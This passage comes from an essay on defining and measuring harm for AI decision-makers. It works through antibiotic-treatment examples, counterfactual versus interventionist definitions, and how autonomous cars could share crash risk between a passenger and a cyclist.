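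| Weak antibiotics | Disease resistant to weak antibiotics (3) for 5/6; cured without side effects (6) for 1/6 | 3.5 |

Suppose a patient's outcome under one option is independent of the outcome under another. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics then make 58% of patients better off and 42% worse off. Weak antibiotics have the same advantage over strong ones. A health service that switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave 69% of patients worse off than no treatment, so the service would then switch back. This cycle doesn't depend on the assumption of independence. Whatever the link between outcomes, weak antibiotics leave between 67% and 83% of patients worse off than no treatment, and each of the first two switches harms at most half the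 patients.

This argument is strong against counting how many people a treatment harms, but it only partly applies to Richens and colleagues, who measure the size of the harm and can keep one default throughout. With no treatment as the default and the scores as utilities, the expected harm is about 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. Each option gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. If the default is always the current treatment, though, the three averages tie, and with any positive λ the agent keeps whichever treatment it started with.

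Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. In a trial of treatment 2, 80% of treated patients recover, against 50% of untreated ones, so the treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. A trial of treatment 1 gives the same figures and therefore the same range. Only knowledge of their mechanisms, such as the allergic reaction, can distinguish the two treatments.

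The problem also makes it hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats an agent as having an internal model of the world and examines what its behaviour reveals about that model. Even if the agent has learned the effects of its actions correctly, its behaviour only narrows the range of harm it might believe they cause. An agent that knows both recovery rates could act the same way whether it believes that treatment 2 harms nobody or that it harms a fifth of patients.

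Sawant and Stensrud prefer the interventionist definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its average utility is lower than that of standard care. Researchers can estimate both averages from an ordinary trial, and ranking by averages never produces a cycle. But the ranking depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes, and it can reverse even between two scales that put the outcomes in the same order. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, ahead of 5 for weak antibiotics and about 4.2 for no treatment. If the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first with an average of 6.7, ahead of 5.8 for weak antibiotics and 5 for strong antibiotics.

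On this definition, neither of the two treatments with 80% recovery does any harm, so it gives no reason to prefer either. That will be unacceptable to someone who thinks killing a patient who would have recovered is worse than failing to save one, but not to someone who thinks only the number of survivors matters. If an agent's designers don't know the mechanism, the interventionist rule is the only one of the two that the agent can apply without guessing. If they do know it, ignoring it seems hard to justify.

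### Who bears the risk

In the examples so far, the harm fell on one person or on an average patient. When a crash is unavoidable, a car's path also determines who is at risk. Suppose the car can take one of two paths, with the following expected harm to its passenger and to a cyclist.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Largest individual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

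Minimising the total favours path 1, while protecting whoever is worst off favours path 2. In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published a planning algorithm that combines both aims with three others: treating people equally, taking account of who is responsible for the danger, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. In the example, a maximum of 8 would rule out path 1, but a maximum of 5 would rule out both paths and leave the choice to the other principles. They calculated risk from the probability of a collision and its estimated severity, and analysed the effect of the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. These simulations test how the planner distributes the risks it predicts, but can't show that the predictions are accurate or that the five principles are weighted correctly.

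Beckers and colleagues suggest a simpler correction. The designer lists the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm, which may include single individuals. The program adds up everyone's harm, then adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than β. On path 1, the average is 5 and the cyclist's harm is 9. With β = 3, the path incurs the penalty, and the car takes path 2 if α is above 2. If every path puts too much harm on some listed group, they all incur the same penalty, and the car again takes the path with the least total harm.

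They also use harm to explain why a hospital shouldn't kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients, even though doing so would minimise the number of deaths. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the default for the five patients is that they die of their illness. If the default is that they stay alive, their deaths are worse than the default, and because the definition allows a failure to act to be a cause, leaving Billy alone would harm five people. Applying the definition therefore requires a prior judgement about what the patients can expect from Billy.

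Small risks to many people raise a further difficulty. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit, and half that at 80% of the limit. If a quick trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000, the average utility is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the slower speed, so the car should drive slowly. Most people would still rather buy the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by giving such small probabilities a weight of zero, as people seem to do with familiar risks. But a manufacturer chooses for all its customers at once, and over a billion trips the faster setting kills about 1,000 people and the slower one about 500.
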